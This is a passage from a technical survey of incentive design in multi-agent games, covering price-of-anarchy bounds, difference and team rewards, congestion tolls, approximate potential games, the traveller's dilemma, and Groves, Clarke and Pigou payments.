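Extra information removes the trade-off. Ramaswamy and colleagues compare the best free item an agent could cover with the best uncovered item it could help bring into use, perhaps by taking over another agent's item. If helping another agent move would bring in a more valuable item, the agent receives Gairing's payoff. Otherwise, it receives the difference reward. In the A and B example, agent 2 can free agent 1 to cover B, so agent 2 gets 0.418 for joining A. In the A and C example, joining A would free nobody, so agent 2 gets nothing for it. This combined rule guarantees 63% at the worst equilibrium and keeps the optimum as an equilibrium. The team reward also keeps the optimum as an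 equilibrium but lacks the 63% guarantee, even though it uses the welfare of the whole system.

Improving the worst equilibrium can also worsen early results. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (Konda, Chandan and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that start with nothing covered and take turns choosing their best action. In covering problems, the team reward guarantees at least half the best possible welfare after one round. Rewards designed to optimise the worst equilibrium can have arbitrarily bad guarantees after a limited number of rounds.

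For example, suppose many agents can cover an item A, worth 1, and each agent j from the second onwards also has a private item worth slightly less than f(j). Under Gairing's rule, every agent joins A on its first turn. Welfare after one round is about 41% of the maximum with ten agents and about 26% with a hundred. Some agents leave A in later rounds, but under the difference reward they would have chosen their private items on their first turn.

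### Congestion games: caring about the total can hurt

The results for matching welfare are even less favourable in congestion games. Suppose a finite number of drivers choose routes, and the delay on each road grows linearly with the number of cars. If each driver minimises their own delay, total delay at the worst equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the minimum. If every driver instead tries to minimise total delay, the bound rises to 3. Some networks reach each bound, so the worst case is worse when drivers try to minimise total delay.

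Both numbers come from one small network. It has three main roads, where the delay is twice the number of cars, and three side roads, where the delay equals the number of cars. Driver 1 can take a short route over main road 1 and side road 1, or a long route over main roads 2 and 3 and side road 2. For drivers 2 and 3, the road numbers shift by one and two, wrapping from 3 back to 1.

If everyone takes the short route, each road carries one car and total delay is 9. If everyone takes the long route, each main road carries two cars and each side road one, so each driver's delay is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and the total is 27. A selfish driver would switch to the short route, where the delay is 6 + 2 = 8. The others would then follow, and total delay would fall to 9. But the first switch adds 1 to the combined delay of the other two drivers, which cancels the first driver's gain. Drivers who care only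 about the total therefore have no reason to switch, even though the total is three times the minimum. If the side roads are as slow as the main roads, selfish drivers can also end up with no reason to switch, at a total of 30 against a minimum of 12, a ratio of 2.5.

The proof that the ratio can't exceed 3 is short when the delay on each road equals the number of cars. Let x be the number of cars on a road at the equilibrium and y the number in the best assignment. Removing one of x cars lowers the road's total delay by 2x − 1, and adding a car raises it by 2x + 1. Since no driver can lower the total by switching to its best-assignment route, the sum of x(2x − 1) over all roads is at most the sum of y(2x + 1). Adding this inequality to the total delay Σx² and rearranging gives

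Σx² ≤ Σ [3y² − (x − y)(x − y − 1) − 2y(y − 1)].

Both subtracted products are at least zero because x and y are whole numbers, so total delay is at most 3Σy².

Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, found the exact worst-case ratio for drivers who are only partly altruistic. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, restate it for drivers who put weight 1 − α on their own delay and weight α on the total. The ratio becomes (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), which rises from 2.5 to 3 as α goes from 0 to 1. They explain that altruistic drivers also count the harm a move does to others, so more outcomes are stable. The extra stable outcomes can include better ones too. Chen and colleagues prove that the total delay in the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + α) times the minimum,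 a bound that falls from 2 to 1 over the same range of α.

A toll equal to the delay a driver causes others creates the same incentives. In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) compared this "marginal cost" toll with the tolls that minimise the worst-case ratio among those that depend only on each road's own delay function. They assumed that the delay functions are polynomials with no negative coefficients.

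| Highest power in the delay | Marginal cost toll | No toll | Best toll that ignores traffic levels | Best toll that varies with traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.15 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 13.00 | 9.58 | 5.33 | 5.10 |
| 3 | 57.36 | 41.54 | 18.36 | 15.55 |

For linear delays, even a fixed toll on each road has a better worst case than the marginal cost toll, which charges drivers for the delay they cause others. Paccagnan and colleagues note that the marginal cost toll keeps the best assignment as an equilibrium, so there is the same trade-off between the best and worst equilibria as in covering problems.

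The effect of altruism on the worst case depends heavily on the type of game. If delays are linear, each driver uses just one road and all drivers have the same roads to choose from, total delay in the worst pure equilibrium is at most 4/(3 + α) times the minimum, so the guarantee improves as altruism, α, increases. In a broad class of games with diminishing returns that includes covering games, Chen and colleagues find that the guarantee stays at half the maximum welfare whatever the agents' levels of altruism.

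In games where users split the cost of shared infrastructure, by contrast, altruism can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose n users share a facility that costs M, and another that costs 1 would serve them just as well. A fully altruistic user won't move alone, because the first facility would still cost M and the second would add 1. Partly altruistic users also stay if M is at most n/(1 − α). The equilibrium can therefore cost n/(1 − α) times as much as the optimum, which matches Chen and colleagues' general bound and grows without limit as α approaches 1.

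The number of drivers matters too. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) notes that marginal cost tolls make every equilibrium optimal when each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, a result that goes back to Pigou's work on road pricing. Earlier research had also shown that these tolls become optimal as more drivers join a fixed network. Paccagnan and colleagues explain that their result differs because they choose the worst network separately for each number of drivers.

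### Whether learners reach the worst equilibria

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, object that the worst case may rarely happen. They prove that the pure equilibria making the bounds for congestion games tight are saddle points of the potential. Under natural learning dynamics, almost no starting point leads to them.

The A and B example has the same weakness. If agent 1 chooses B with probability q and agent 2 covers A with probability y, expected welfare is 1 + qy. When both probabilities are above zero, each agent gains by raising its own probability, so gradient learners reach a welfare of 2 from any such start. The equilibrium with welfare 1 affects only learners that start at it or get no signal from a tie.

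A small change makes the bad equilibrium stable. In an example from Konda and colleagues, agent 1 can cover an item worth 1 or a shared item worth slightly more, say 1.1. Agent 2 can cover the shared item or one worth 0.1. Under the team reward, if agent 1 covers the shared item and agent 2 covers the small one, welfare is 1.2, and either agent would lower it by moving alone. The best possible welfare is 2.1.

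How often agents end at the bad equilibrium depends on the learners. Gradient learners starting from uniformly random probabilities end there less than 2% of the time. If the agents start with nothing covered and take turns choosing their best action, with agent 1 first, they end there every time. Under Gairing's rule, agent 2 would receive 0.46 for joining the shared item, agent 1 would leave, and welfare would be 2.1.

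Piliouras and colleagues also criticise the ratio because it depends on where zero is set on the welfare scale. In the A and B example, adding 10 to the welfare of every outcome changes the worst-case ratio from 1/2 to 11/12 without changing any agent's incentives.

### Games with a changing state

Zhang and colleagues extend the smoothness bound to Markov games with decoupled dynamics, where each agent's actions affect only its own state. They require the inequality to hold at every step, with the same λ and μ, for every two combinations of states and actions. When agent i deviates, both its state and its action change to those in the better outcome. Earlier extensions applied the condition to long-run payoffs, where it is much harder to check.

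The proof compares one run under the equilibrium policies with a separate run under the best policies. If agent i alone switches to its policy from the second run, its path has the same distribution as in that run, and the other agents' paths have the same distribution as in the first. We can therefore average the inequality over both runs and sum it over the steps. No agent gains by switching, so total welfare at the equilibrium is at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best that local policies can achieve. The same argument works for a discounted sum.

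In the treasure-covering game from the section on changing states, this gives the same guarantees as before: one half for the team and difference rewards, and 63% for Gairing's rule. Zhang and colleagues also trained three agents on a seven-by-seven grid in ten-step runs. The agents covered about 50 in total treasure under each of the three rules, compared with a best value of about 70, so Gairing's rule showed no visible advantage there despite its better guarantee.

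A guarantee about the equilibria at each step is not enough, even with decoupled dynamics. In Zhang and colleagues' counterexample, two agents each choose A or B at the start, and their choices determine the shared reward at two later steps.

| Choices | Reward at step 2 | Reward at step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One A, one B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If step 2 were a game of its own, its worst equilibrium would be for both agents to choose at random with equal probability, which yields 1 out of a possible 2. At step 3, the only equilibrium is for both to choose B, which is also the best outcome. Each step therefore has a price of anarchy of at least 1/2. In the whole game, however, one equilibrium is for each agent to choose A with probability 3/4, which yields an average of 1.75 out of 4, or 7/16.

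Smoothness would have ruled this out because it constrains every pair of outcomes, so the inequalities for separate steps can be added together. The price of anarchy at a step constrains only that step's equilibria, which may not be the equilibria of the whole game. The shortfall here is small and comes from an equilibrium in which the agents randomise. The worst pure equilibrium, in which both agents choose A, still achieves exactly half the best total.

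If the agents share a state, the loss has no such limit. Suppose the rewards at each step depend only on the current state, and the agents' actions determine the next one. As in the opening example, the next state is worth 100 if both agents choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. Each step taken alone has a price of anarchy of 1, because actions don't affect the rewards within that step, but the agents can still settle on 1% of the best welfare.

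## Approximate matches: guarantees and counterexamples

A designer often can't match payoffs to welfare exactly. Agents may have small costs of their own, or the designer may have only a rough model of what would have happened under the default action. The mismatch α is the largest gap, over all unilateral deviations, between the change in the deviating agent's payoff and the change in welfare. If α is 0, welfare is an exact potential.

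A small α limits how much one agent can reduce welfare with one profitable change of behaviour. But a long series of such changes by several agents can remove almost all the welfare, even if each change reduces it only slightly.

### Common interest and conflict

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) represents a finite one-shot game as a network. Each joint action is a point, and a line connects two points if they differ in just one agent's action. Each line is labeled with the amount that agent gains by switching.

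Every finite game is the sum of three parts. The non-strategic part is the portion of each agent's payoff that doesn't depend on its own action, such as the subtracted term in a difference reward. In the potential part, an agent's gain from changing its action equals the change in a single function shared by all agents. In the harmonic part, these gains circulate, as in matching pennies. A game has an exact potential if and only if its harmonic part is zero.

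One of their examples has three drivers and two roads. The first driver loses 2 for every other driver on the same road. If the second and third drivers share a road, the second loses 1 and the third gains 1. The interaction between those two is purely harmonic. The first driver's interaction with each of the others is half potential and half harmonic, because the others neither gain nor lose by sharing a road with the first driver. In the potential part, the first driver and the driver sharing the road each lose 1. In the harmonic part, the first driver loses another 1 and the other driver gains 1 back.

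The potential is therefore minus the number of drivers who share the first driver's road. If both others are on that road and the first driver leaves, their payoff rises by 4 but the potential rises by only 2. No deviation has a larger gap, so α is 2. Candogan and colleagues choose the potential game that minimizes the sum of squared errors over all deviations, whereas α depends only on the largest error.

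Loops of deviations also limit how well any potential can fit. Suppose the movers' gains around a loop of k deviations add up to g. The changes in any potential around the loop add up to zero, so for at least one deviation, the mover's gain and the change in potential must differ by at least |g|/k. In matching pennies, the gains add up to 8 over four deviations, so α is at least 2 for any potential. In the coordination game from the section on changing states, the gains add up to −27 over four deviations, so α is at least 6.75.

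The non-strategic part affects how good the equilibria look, but not which joint actions are equilibria. Candogan and colleagues show that it can be chosen to make the equilibria exactly those outcomes where no agent could do better without another doing worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the designer could add 5 to each agent's payoff whenever the other defects. Mutual defection then gives each agent 6, and no outcome gives either of them more. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, and the designer still loses whatever cooperation would have produced. Once a designer has altered the payoffs, their sum may no longer be a good measure of welfare.

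### What a small mismatch guarantees

In a Markov game, α compares long-run payoffs. Let ΔVᵢ be the change in agent i's discounted payoff when it alone switches policy, and ΔW the change in discounted welfare. The condition is

−α ≤ ΔVᵢ − ΔW ≤ α

for every agent, every start state, every pair of policies for that agent and every choice of policies by the others.

In *Markov α-Potential Games* (2025), Guo, Li and colleagues call a game a "Markov α-potential game" if some function, not necessarily welfare, satisfies this condition. They prove that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions is one for some α, so membership in the class guarantees nothing by itself. Etesami notes that if payoffs at each step lie between 0 and 1, no deviation can change a discounted payoff by more than 1/(1−γ), so a constant function satisfies the condition with α = 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, this α is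 10. *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026), a paper on traffic assignment, also warns that α can be arbitrarily large.

When α is small, policies that maximise welfare are an approximate equilibrium. If one agent deviates from them, ΔW is at most 0, so ΔVᵢ is at most α, which makes the policies an α-equilibrium. Policies that only come within ε of the maximum welfare are an (α + ε)-equilibrium, a result that *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games* (2026) uses for games in continuous time.

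If a single agent deviates from an equilibrium, ΔVᵢ is at most 0, so the change in welfare, ΔW, is at most α. For an ε-equilibrium, the bound is α + ε.

Learners may leave the best policies despite the first guarantee, because any gain from leaving, even one smaller than α, gives an agent a reason to do so.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Suppose agent i receives rᵢ(s, a) = w(s, a) + ξᵢ(s, a), where w is the collective result of the step and ξᵢ is a private term of size at most κ. The agent's discounted payoff is then W plus the discounted sum of its private terms, which lies between −κ/(1−γ) and κ/(1−γ). A deviation can change this sum by at most the width of that range, so

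α ≤ 2κ/(1 − γ).

With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2. The mismatch reaches this bound if, at every step, one policy adds 0.1 to the agent's reward and another subtracts 0.1 from it.

Guo and colleagues give a weaker bound of 2κ/(1−γ)², which is 20 here. If w lies between 0 and 1, discounted welfare is at most 10, so this bound is uninformative, unlike the bound of 2. Their proof allows for a change of state at every step of the deviation and each time adds the largest possible difference in all later private terms, so it counts the same terms repeatedly. Their computed estimates of α for a three-agent game with κ = 0.1 grew much more slowly with γ than their bound.

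The difference matters in the restrain/take example, where taking lowers welfare by 8. With κ = 0.1, private terms can shift the comparison by at most 2, so the agent still restrains. It could prefer to take only if κ were above 0.4. A bound of 20 on the shift would not establish which action the agent prefers, because 20 exceeds the welfare loss of 8.

The same reasoning covers an agent that receives the team reward but has a discount factor γᵢ lower than the designer's γ. If w lies between 0 and 1, the agent's payoff falls short of W by between 0 and 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γᵢ), so α can't exceed that difference, which is about 0.91 for γ = 0.9 and γᵢ = 0.89. This 0.01 difference in discount factor can therefore raise α as much as a private term of about 0.045 at every step.

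Step-by-step difference rewards, which reversed the incentive in the restrain/take example, can also come close to a match. The trouble there was that one action changed the state for certain. Suppose instead that a change in one agent's action shifts the probabilities of the next state by at most p in total, and that the subtracted baseline varies by at most R. Compare a run with the deviation to a run without it. As long as the two runs have stayed together, they separate at the next step with probability at most p. From then on, their remaining baselines can differ by at most R/(1−γ). Discounting and adding over all steps gives

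α ≤ γpR/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this is 0.09 for p = 0.001. For p = 0.1 it is 9, which is nearly the whole range of discounted welfare.

One agent among many usually has little influence on a shared state, so larger populations can bring a game closer to having a potential. Guo and colleagues study congestion games in which the share of agents on each road affects future road conditions. Their candidate potential function is the discounted sum of Rosenthal's potential at each step. If everything else in their bound stays fixed, α shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of agents. *BSDE Approach for α-Potential Stochastic Differential Games* (2025) proves the same rate for a class of continuous-time games in which each agent's influence on the others fades as the population grows.

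When payoffs are selfish, however, Rosenthal's potential differs from welfare, so a larger population only brings the game closer to a potential that the designer doesn't want to maximise.

For a particular game, the designer can try to compute α directly. With the other agents' policies fixed, agent i's largest gap is the difference between the highest and lowest discounted sums of rᵢ − w that it can bring about. Finding each of these two values is an ordinary single-agent problem, but searching over everything the other agents might do is hard. A designer with no particular potential in mind can use a linear program that Guo and colleagues propose for finding the potential with the smallest worst gap. The program has infinitely many constraints, one for each possible deviation, so they solve it approximately.

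### Learning with a mismatch

With a mismatch, the known guarantees for gradient learners stop short of an equilibrium, however long the agents train. Guo and colleagues consider agents that all follow the gradients of their own payoffs, and average over T iterations the most that any agent could gain by deviating. One of their bounds on this average is proportional to

√(C/T + n²α),

where n is the number of agents and C is the range of the potential. More training shrinks the first term but not the second.

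The mismatch between the agents' payoffs and the potential recurs at every iteration. An update that improves an agent's own payoff can raise the potential by up to α less than it raises the payoff, or even lower the potential. Far from equilibrium, the agents' gains are large enough to outweigh this error. The gains shrink as the agents approach equilibrium, and the proof can no longer guarantee that the potential rises.

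Guo and colleagues also analyse a method in which only the agent with the most to gain updates its policy, and only in one state at a time. Its bound grows more slowly with the number of agents, but it requires a coordinator to pick the agent. It also has an error that remains while α is positive.

Etesami proves bounds for agents that see only the state and their own actions and costs. If they keep their policies fixed while collecting samples, the lasting error from the mismatch is proportional to α^(1/6). If they update after every step, it is proportional to α^(2/15). To halve that error, the designer would have to make α 64 times smaller in the first case and about 181 times smaller in the second.

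Such bounds are informative only when α is tiny. The thresholds below assume ten agents with two actions each, γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, and they ignore constant factors. By Etesami's comparison, the better of two bounds from Guo and colleagues improves on the trivial limit of 10 only if α is below about 0.000005, even if the distribution of states is as favourable as possible. Etesami's bound for agents that collect samples first improves on that limit if α is below about 0.00025, provided that each agent has little effect on the state. These are worst-case figures, and in Guo and colleagues' simulations the agents could gain far less by deviating than the bound allows.

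Etesami also proves a sharper result in which the mismatch adds only α to the error. The potential must be the discounted sum of some function of the state and joint action, which discounted welfare is by definition. The agents must also estimate how their actions affect the potential rather than their own payoffs. They then update to increase the potential, so α matters only when we measure how much an agent could gain in its own payoff by deviating. Errors from biased estimates and from the agents' influence on the state remain.

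When the potential is welfare, this means training the agents on the team reward and then checking whether their private interests would lead them to deviate. A designer can do this when they control the learning algorithm. If the agents learn from their own payoffs instead, only the weaker guarantees apply.

### How much welfare an equilibrium keeps

Smoothness, the condition from the previous section, leads to a guarantee about welfare itself. Suppose that welfare satisfies the smoothness inequality when every agent's payoff is W. Let a be an equilibrium under the actual, mismatched payoffs, and let W* be the highest achievable welfare. The sum in the inequality then has one term per agent, the change in welfare if that agent alone switched from a to its part in the best joint action. No single agent could raise welfare by more than α, so each of the n terms is at most α. This leaves nα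 + W(a) ≥ λW* − μW(a), and therefore

W(a) ≥ (λW* − nα) / (1 + μ).

Suppose ten agents in a covering problem, where λ and μ are both 1, could achieve a welfare of 20. With an exact match, every equilibrium has welfare of at least 10. With α = 0.2, the guarantee falls to 9. It reaches zero when α is 2, the average welfare per agent at the optimum.

The same argument applies to discounted welfare in the Markov games with decoupled dynamics from the previous section. *Analyzing Best-Response Dynamics for Cooperation in Markov Potential Games* (Chen et al., 2026) also extends smoothness to Markov potential games and uses it to bound the welfare that agents can lose when they update their policies one at a time.

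A mismatch can strengthen a poor equilibrium without breaking the guarantee. In the A and B example from the previous section, the outcome in which agent 1 covers A and agent 2 is idle was an equilibrium under the team reward only because of ties. Suppose agent 1 gets an extra 0.05 for choosing A, and agent 2 gets an extra 0.05 for staying idle. Either agent would now lose 0.05 by switching on its own, so the outcome is stable, with welfare of 1 out of a possible 2. Even so, only about 0.5% of starting points lead gradient learners to it.

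### The traveller's dilemma

The traveller's dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, has a small private term and a very poor equilibrium. Two travellers each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower of the two claims. If the claims differ, the traveller with the lower claim also gets a bonus of 2, and the other pays a penalty of 2.

Each traveller's payoff is the lower claim, which is common to both, plus a private term of size at most 2. The bonus and penalty cancel, so the payoffs add up to twice the lower claim, and we can use the lower claim as welfare. By the formula for private terms in a one-shot game, α is at most 2 × 2 = 4. It is exactly 4 because, when the other traveller claims 50, switching from 51 to 49 raises the mover's payoff by 3 (from 48 to 51) and reduces the lower claim by 1 (from 50 to 49).

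The only pure equilibrium is for both travellers to claim 2. If both claim the same number above 2, either can gain 1 by claiming one less. If the claims differ, the higher claimant can avoid the penalty by matching the lower claim. But if both claim 2, a traveller who claims more gets 0 instead of 2.

If both start at 100 and take turns choosing their best claim, the first moves are as follows.

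| Move | Claims | Payoffs | Mover's gain | Lower claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | – | 100 |
| First traveller claims 99 | 99, 100 | 101, 97 | 1 | 99 |
| Second traveller claims 98 | 99, 98 | 96, 100 | 3 | 98 |
| First traveller claims 97 | 97, 98 | 99, 95 | 3 | 97 |

Each undercut lowers welfare by only 1, but 98 of them lower it from 100 to 2. If welfare were an exact potential, improving moves couldn't lower it. With a mismatch of α, an improving move can lower welfare by nearly α, and k such moves can lower it by nearly kα.

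Both simple guarantees still hold. Claiming 100 each is an α-equilibrium because neither traveller can gain more than 1 by deviating. When both claim 2, neither traveller can raise the lower claim alone, so no single deviation raises it by more than 4. The problem is that the travellers can do better only if both raise their claims.

The welfare guarantee for smooth games gives no protection here because the lower claim isn't a smooth objective. Let a be the outcome where both travellers claim 2, and a* the one where both claim 100. If either traveller alone switches from 2 to 100, the lower claim stays at 2, so the sum in the smoothness inequality is 0. The inequality then requires 2 ≥ 100λ − 2μ, so λ/(1 + μ) can be at most 2%. Even with an exact match, the guarantee would be a welfare of at most 2.

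If both travellers received the lower claim, every pair of equal claims would be an equilibrium, including 100 each. The bonus and penalty remove all of these equilibria except the worst, in which both claim 2. People often claim much more than 2, as the section on experiments describes.

A designer who controls the learning rule can stop the undercutting by having agents ignore gains of α or less. Any move an agent still makes raises its payoff by more than α and therefore raises welfare. In a finite one-shot game, agents that take turns must eventually stop at an α-equilibrium. With a threshold of 4, travellers who start at 100 would stay there. But the threshold doesn't help travellers who start at 2, and agents that respond to every gain would still undercut each other.

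### Losing sight of one agent

A mismatch can also appear after the design is finished. In *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) start from one-shot games in which welfare is an exact potential, then suppose that agent 1 can no longer observe agent 2's action. Agent 1 still knows its payoff for each action agent 2 might take, but it has to replace these payoffs with a single number, such as the highest, lowest or average.

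Suppose that changing agent 2's action alters agent 1's payoff by at most ε, whatever the other agents do. If agent 1's substitute for its payoff lies between the lowest and highest payoffs that agent 2's actions could produce, with the others' actions fixed, it is wrong by at most ε, and the resulting mismatch is at most 2ε.

Yet Brown and colleagues prove that, however small ε is, there are games in which this one failure makes every equilibrium arbitrarily bad. The result holds for any way of choosing the substitute number, as long as the number depends on the set of possible payoffs and rises when all of those payoffs rise.

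With only two agents, the total loss would be at most 2ε, because agent 1 would choose an action within 2ε of its best and agent 2 would respond in the way that is best for welfare. A third agent makes something like the undercutting in the traveller's dilemma possible.

For example, suppose agents 1 and 3 each choose a rung of a ladder, from 0 to 100. If both are on rung k, welfare is k/100. If agent 3 is on rung k and agent 1 is one rung below, welfare is k/100 − 0.015. Any other combination is far worse. Agent 2 has a switch, and turning it on lowers welfare by about 1. Agents 2 and 3 receive welfare as their payoff. Agent 1 also receives welfare, plus 1 to compensate when the switch is on, so welfare is still an exact potential. The table gives agent 1's payoff when agent 3 is on rung k, where v = k/100.

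| Agent 1's choice | Switch off | Switch on | Highest | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rung k | v | v − 0.02 | v | v − 0.02 | v − 0.01 |
| Rung k − 1 | v − 0.015 | v + 0.005 | v + 0.005 | v − 0.015 | v − 0.005 |

Agent 2 always leaves the switch off. If agent 1 can see this, it stays on rung k, and the top rung is an equilibrium with welfare 1. If agent 1 can't see the switch, its highest, lowest and average payoffs are all 0.005 higher on rung k − 1. Agent 1 steps down, and welfare falls by 0.015. Agent 3 then gains 0.005 by following. The two agents repeat this at every rung, and the only remaining pure equilibrium is at the bottom, where welfare is 0.

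The switch never changes agent 1's payoff by more than 0.02. With 1,000 rungs and all the small differences ten times smaller, the limit would be 0.002, and the agents would still lose everything.

Brown and colleagues also show that adding noise doesn't solve the problem. With an exact potential, log-linear learning spends most of its time at the best outcome, but in these games it can end up favouring arbitrarily bad ones.

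The team reward does somewhat better than payoffs that only have welfare as their potential, although the two are equivalent when agents have full information. In the ladder example, agent 1's compensating payment made agent 2 look unimportant. Under the team reward, the switch would change agent 1's payoff by about 1, so agent 2 would no longer count as weakly coupled. But even with the team reward, log-linear learners can abandon efficient equilibria when they lose information about a weakly coupled agent. No general rule for choosing the substitute prevents this.

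Brown and colleagues also found a limit on the harm possible in a potential game under log-linear learning. The limit depends on the total number of joint actions, so systems with more actions are more vulnerable. A small game allows only a few harmful steps, so its total loss stays small if the coupling is weak enough.

The other positive result is that a failure can be safer when it affects more agents. If the agents have the team reward and every agent loses sight of the same weakly coupled agent, log-linear learning still favours the best outcomes. When all the agents that can't see it use the same substitute, they still share a single perceived payoff, which is close to welfare. In the ladder example, by contrast, one agent had a distorted view and another kept responding to it accurately.

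They also propose a test of whether a given set of substitute payoffs is sufficiently aligned with the original potential. If it is, losing sight of weakly coupled agents does no harm. Designers could use such a test before deployment, but only for failures and games they have foreseen.

### Errors in the welfare function

The designer's welfare function may itself be wrong. Let W be true welfare and Ŵ the function that the designer uses, and suppose that the two never differ by more than δ. If â maximises Ŵ and a* maximises W, then

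W(â) ≥ Ŵ(â) − δ ≥ Ŵ(a*) − δ ≥ W(a*) − 2δ.

The first and last steps follow from the error bound, and the middle step holds because Ŵ is highest at â. Maximising Ŵ therefore loses at most 2δ of true welfare.

For discounted welfare, errors at each step add up. If w lies between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and the designer's estimate of w is wrong by at most 0.01 at every step, then δ is at most 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10.

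Learners may stop at an equilibrium that doesn't maximise Ŵ. If Ŵ is an exact potential for their payoffs, any deviation changes Ŵ and true welfare W by amounts that differ by at most 2δ, so all the guarantees above apply with mismatch α = 2δ.

An error that all agents share is much less dangerous than errors of the same size in their private payoffs. When agents improve one at a time, every move raises Ŵ, so true welfare can never fall more than 2δ below its starting value, however many moves they make. With δ = 2, the mismatch is at most 4, as in the traveller's dilemma, but the agents can lose at most 4 from their starting point, compared with 98 there.

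This protection depends on the error being small for every joint action, not just on average, because agents that raise Ŵ move towards outcomes that Ŵ overvalues. Twenty agents with two actions each have about a million joint actions. If Ŵ is exactly right for all but one of these and gives that one a value far above the true maximum, the mistaken joint action has the highest Ŵ, so it is always an equilibrium. A designer who checked Ŵ on 1,000 joint actions chosen at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the mistake.

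## Theory and field evidence on paying agents that have their own preferences

People and companies already have preferences, and a designer can only add payments to them. Let vᵢ(a) be the value in money of the joint action a to agent i, and let welfare be the sum of these values. If the designer pays agent i the total value that a has for everyone else, the agent's payoff becomes

vᵢ(a) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a) = W(a).

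This is the team reward, so W is an exact potential, as proved in the section on one-shot games. Economists call the added sum a Groves payment, after Theodore Groves, who analysed such payments in 1973.

The designer usually doesn't know how much each agent values each outcome, so the agents have to report it. The designer then picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and pays each agent the sum of the others' reported values for that outcome. An agent's payoff is therefore its own true value plus the others' reported values. If the agent reports honestly, the designer picks the outcome that maximises this payoff, so no other report can do better, whatever the others report.

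For example, suppose three agents must jointly choose A or B. A is worth 10 to agent 1 and nothing to the others. B is worth 6 to agent 2, 3 to agent 3 and nothing to agent 1. If all three report honestly, A is chosen because its total value is 10 and B's is 9. The Groves payments are 0 to agent 1 and 10 to each of the others, so the designer pays out 20 for a decision worth 10.

Edward Clarke's 1971 version subtracts the highest total that the others could have had without the agent. The agent's report can't affect this term, so the agent's incentives stay the same. Without agent 1, the others would have chosen B and received 9, so agent 1 pays 9 and keeps a net gain of 1. Agents 2 and 3 don't change the decision, so they pay nothing. Clarke's payment gives each agent a difference reward in which the others choose again without the agent. Garrido-Merchán pairs Clarke's payment with the counterfactual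 baselines used in reinforcement learning.

### Budgets, private information and collusion

If the designer split agent 1's payment of 9 between agents 2 and 3, agent 2 could gain by reporting that B is worth 6.5 instead of 6. A would still win, but agent 1 would pay 9.5 and agent 2 would receive part of the extra 0.5. The money therefore has to go to someone whose reports don't affect the amount. This is the budget problem from the section on one-shot games, where payoffs that made welfare the potential could rarely add up to welfare.

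Each agent also has the burden of working out and disclosing what every possible outcome is worth to it. Anagnostides and colleagues think such schemes are often impractical at scale, and give the example of auctioning every use of content among millions of AI agents.

Groups can also gain by lying together, since an exact potential limits only what one agent can gain alone. If agent 2 alone raises its report to 20, B wins, but agent 2 pays 7 for something worth 6 to it. If agents 2 and 3 both report 20, B wins and neither pays anything, because either report alone would have been enough. Welfare falls from 10 to 9. The same lie would work if B were worth only 1 to each of them, and welfare would then fall from 10 to 2.

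### Pigou's two roads

Drivers don't need to report anything if the designer can measure the harm that each choice does to others. In 1920, Arthur Pigou proposed charging people for that harm. The standard example has two roads between the same towns and so many drivers that no single driver noticeably affects travel times. The first road always takes one hour. The second takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it.

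The second road never takes more than an hour, so selfish drivers all choose it and everyone spends an hour travelling. The average time is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 0.75 hours. Each driver on the second road slows the x drivers there, and the total delay caused per driver is x. A toll worth x hours raises the cost of the second road to 2x. Drivers are indifferent between the roads when 2x = 1, so half of them take each road.

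Without the toll, selfish drivers settle where the potential, x²/2 + (1 − x), is lowest, at x = 1. As in Rosenthal's congestion games, this potential differs from total travel time. The toll changes x²/2 to x², which makes the potential equal to total travel time. Hierons (2024), in *Spreading the Jam*, uses this idea to compute traffic equilibria for New York, treating each one as the solution to a "pseudo-planner's problem" in which the planner counts only the time each driver spends on a road and ignores the delay to others.

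A fixed toll worth half an hour would produce the same split, but the designer would have to know the best split beforehand. If roadworks then lengthened the trip on the first road to 1.2 hours, the fixed toll would put 70% of drivers on the second road, when the best share is 60%. A toll equal to x would adjust by itself to give the 60% share.

The toll alone leaves the drivers no better off. Those on the first road still spend an hour, and those on the second spend half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour. The whole gain of 0.25 hours per driver is toll revenue, so drivers benefit only if that revenue is returned to them in some form. The example also depends on each driver having a negligible effect on traffic. With a few large drivers, such tolls can lead to a worse equilibrium than no toll, as shown in the section on worst cases.

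### Prices that find the efficient state

William Sandholm showed in 2002 that a planner can use such prices without knowing the drivers' preferences. Suppose the first road is scenic, and drivers value the view at anywhere from 0 to 1 hour, spread evenly. The planner doesn't know these values and charges x on the second road as before. A driver who values the view at θ takes the second road if 2x is less than 1 − θ. Traffic settles with one third of drivers on the second road, which is the best split when welfare includes the view. Without the toll, half of them would use it.

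Drivers don't need to calculate any of this. With the toll in place, total cost acts as a potential function, so it falls whenever a driver moves to a cheaper road. If total cost has a single low point, drivers who tend to move to cheaper roads will approach that point wherever they start. Sandholm called this evolutionary implementation.

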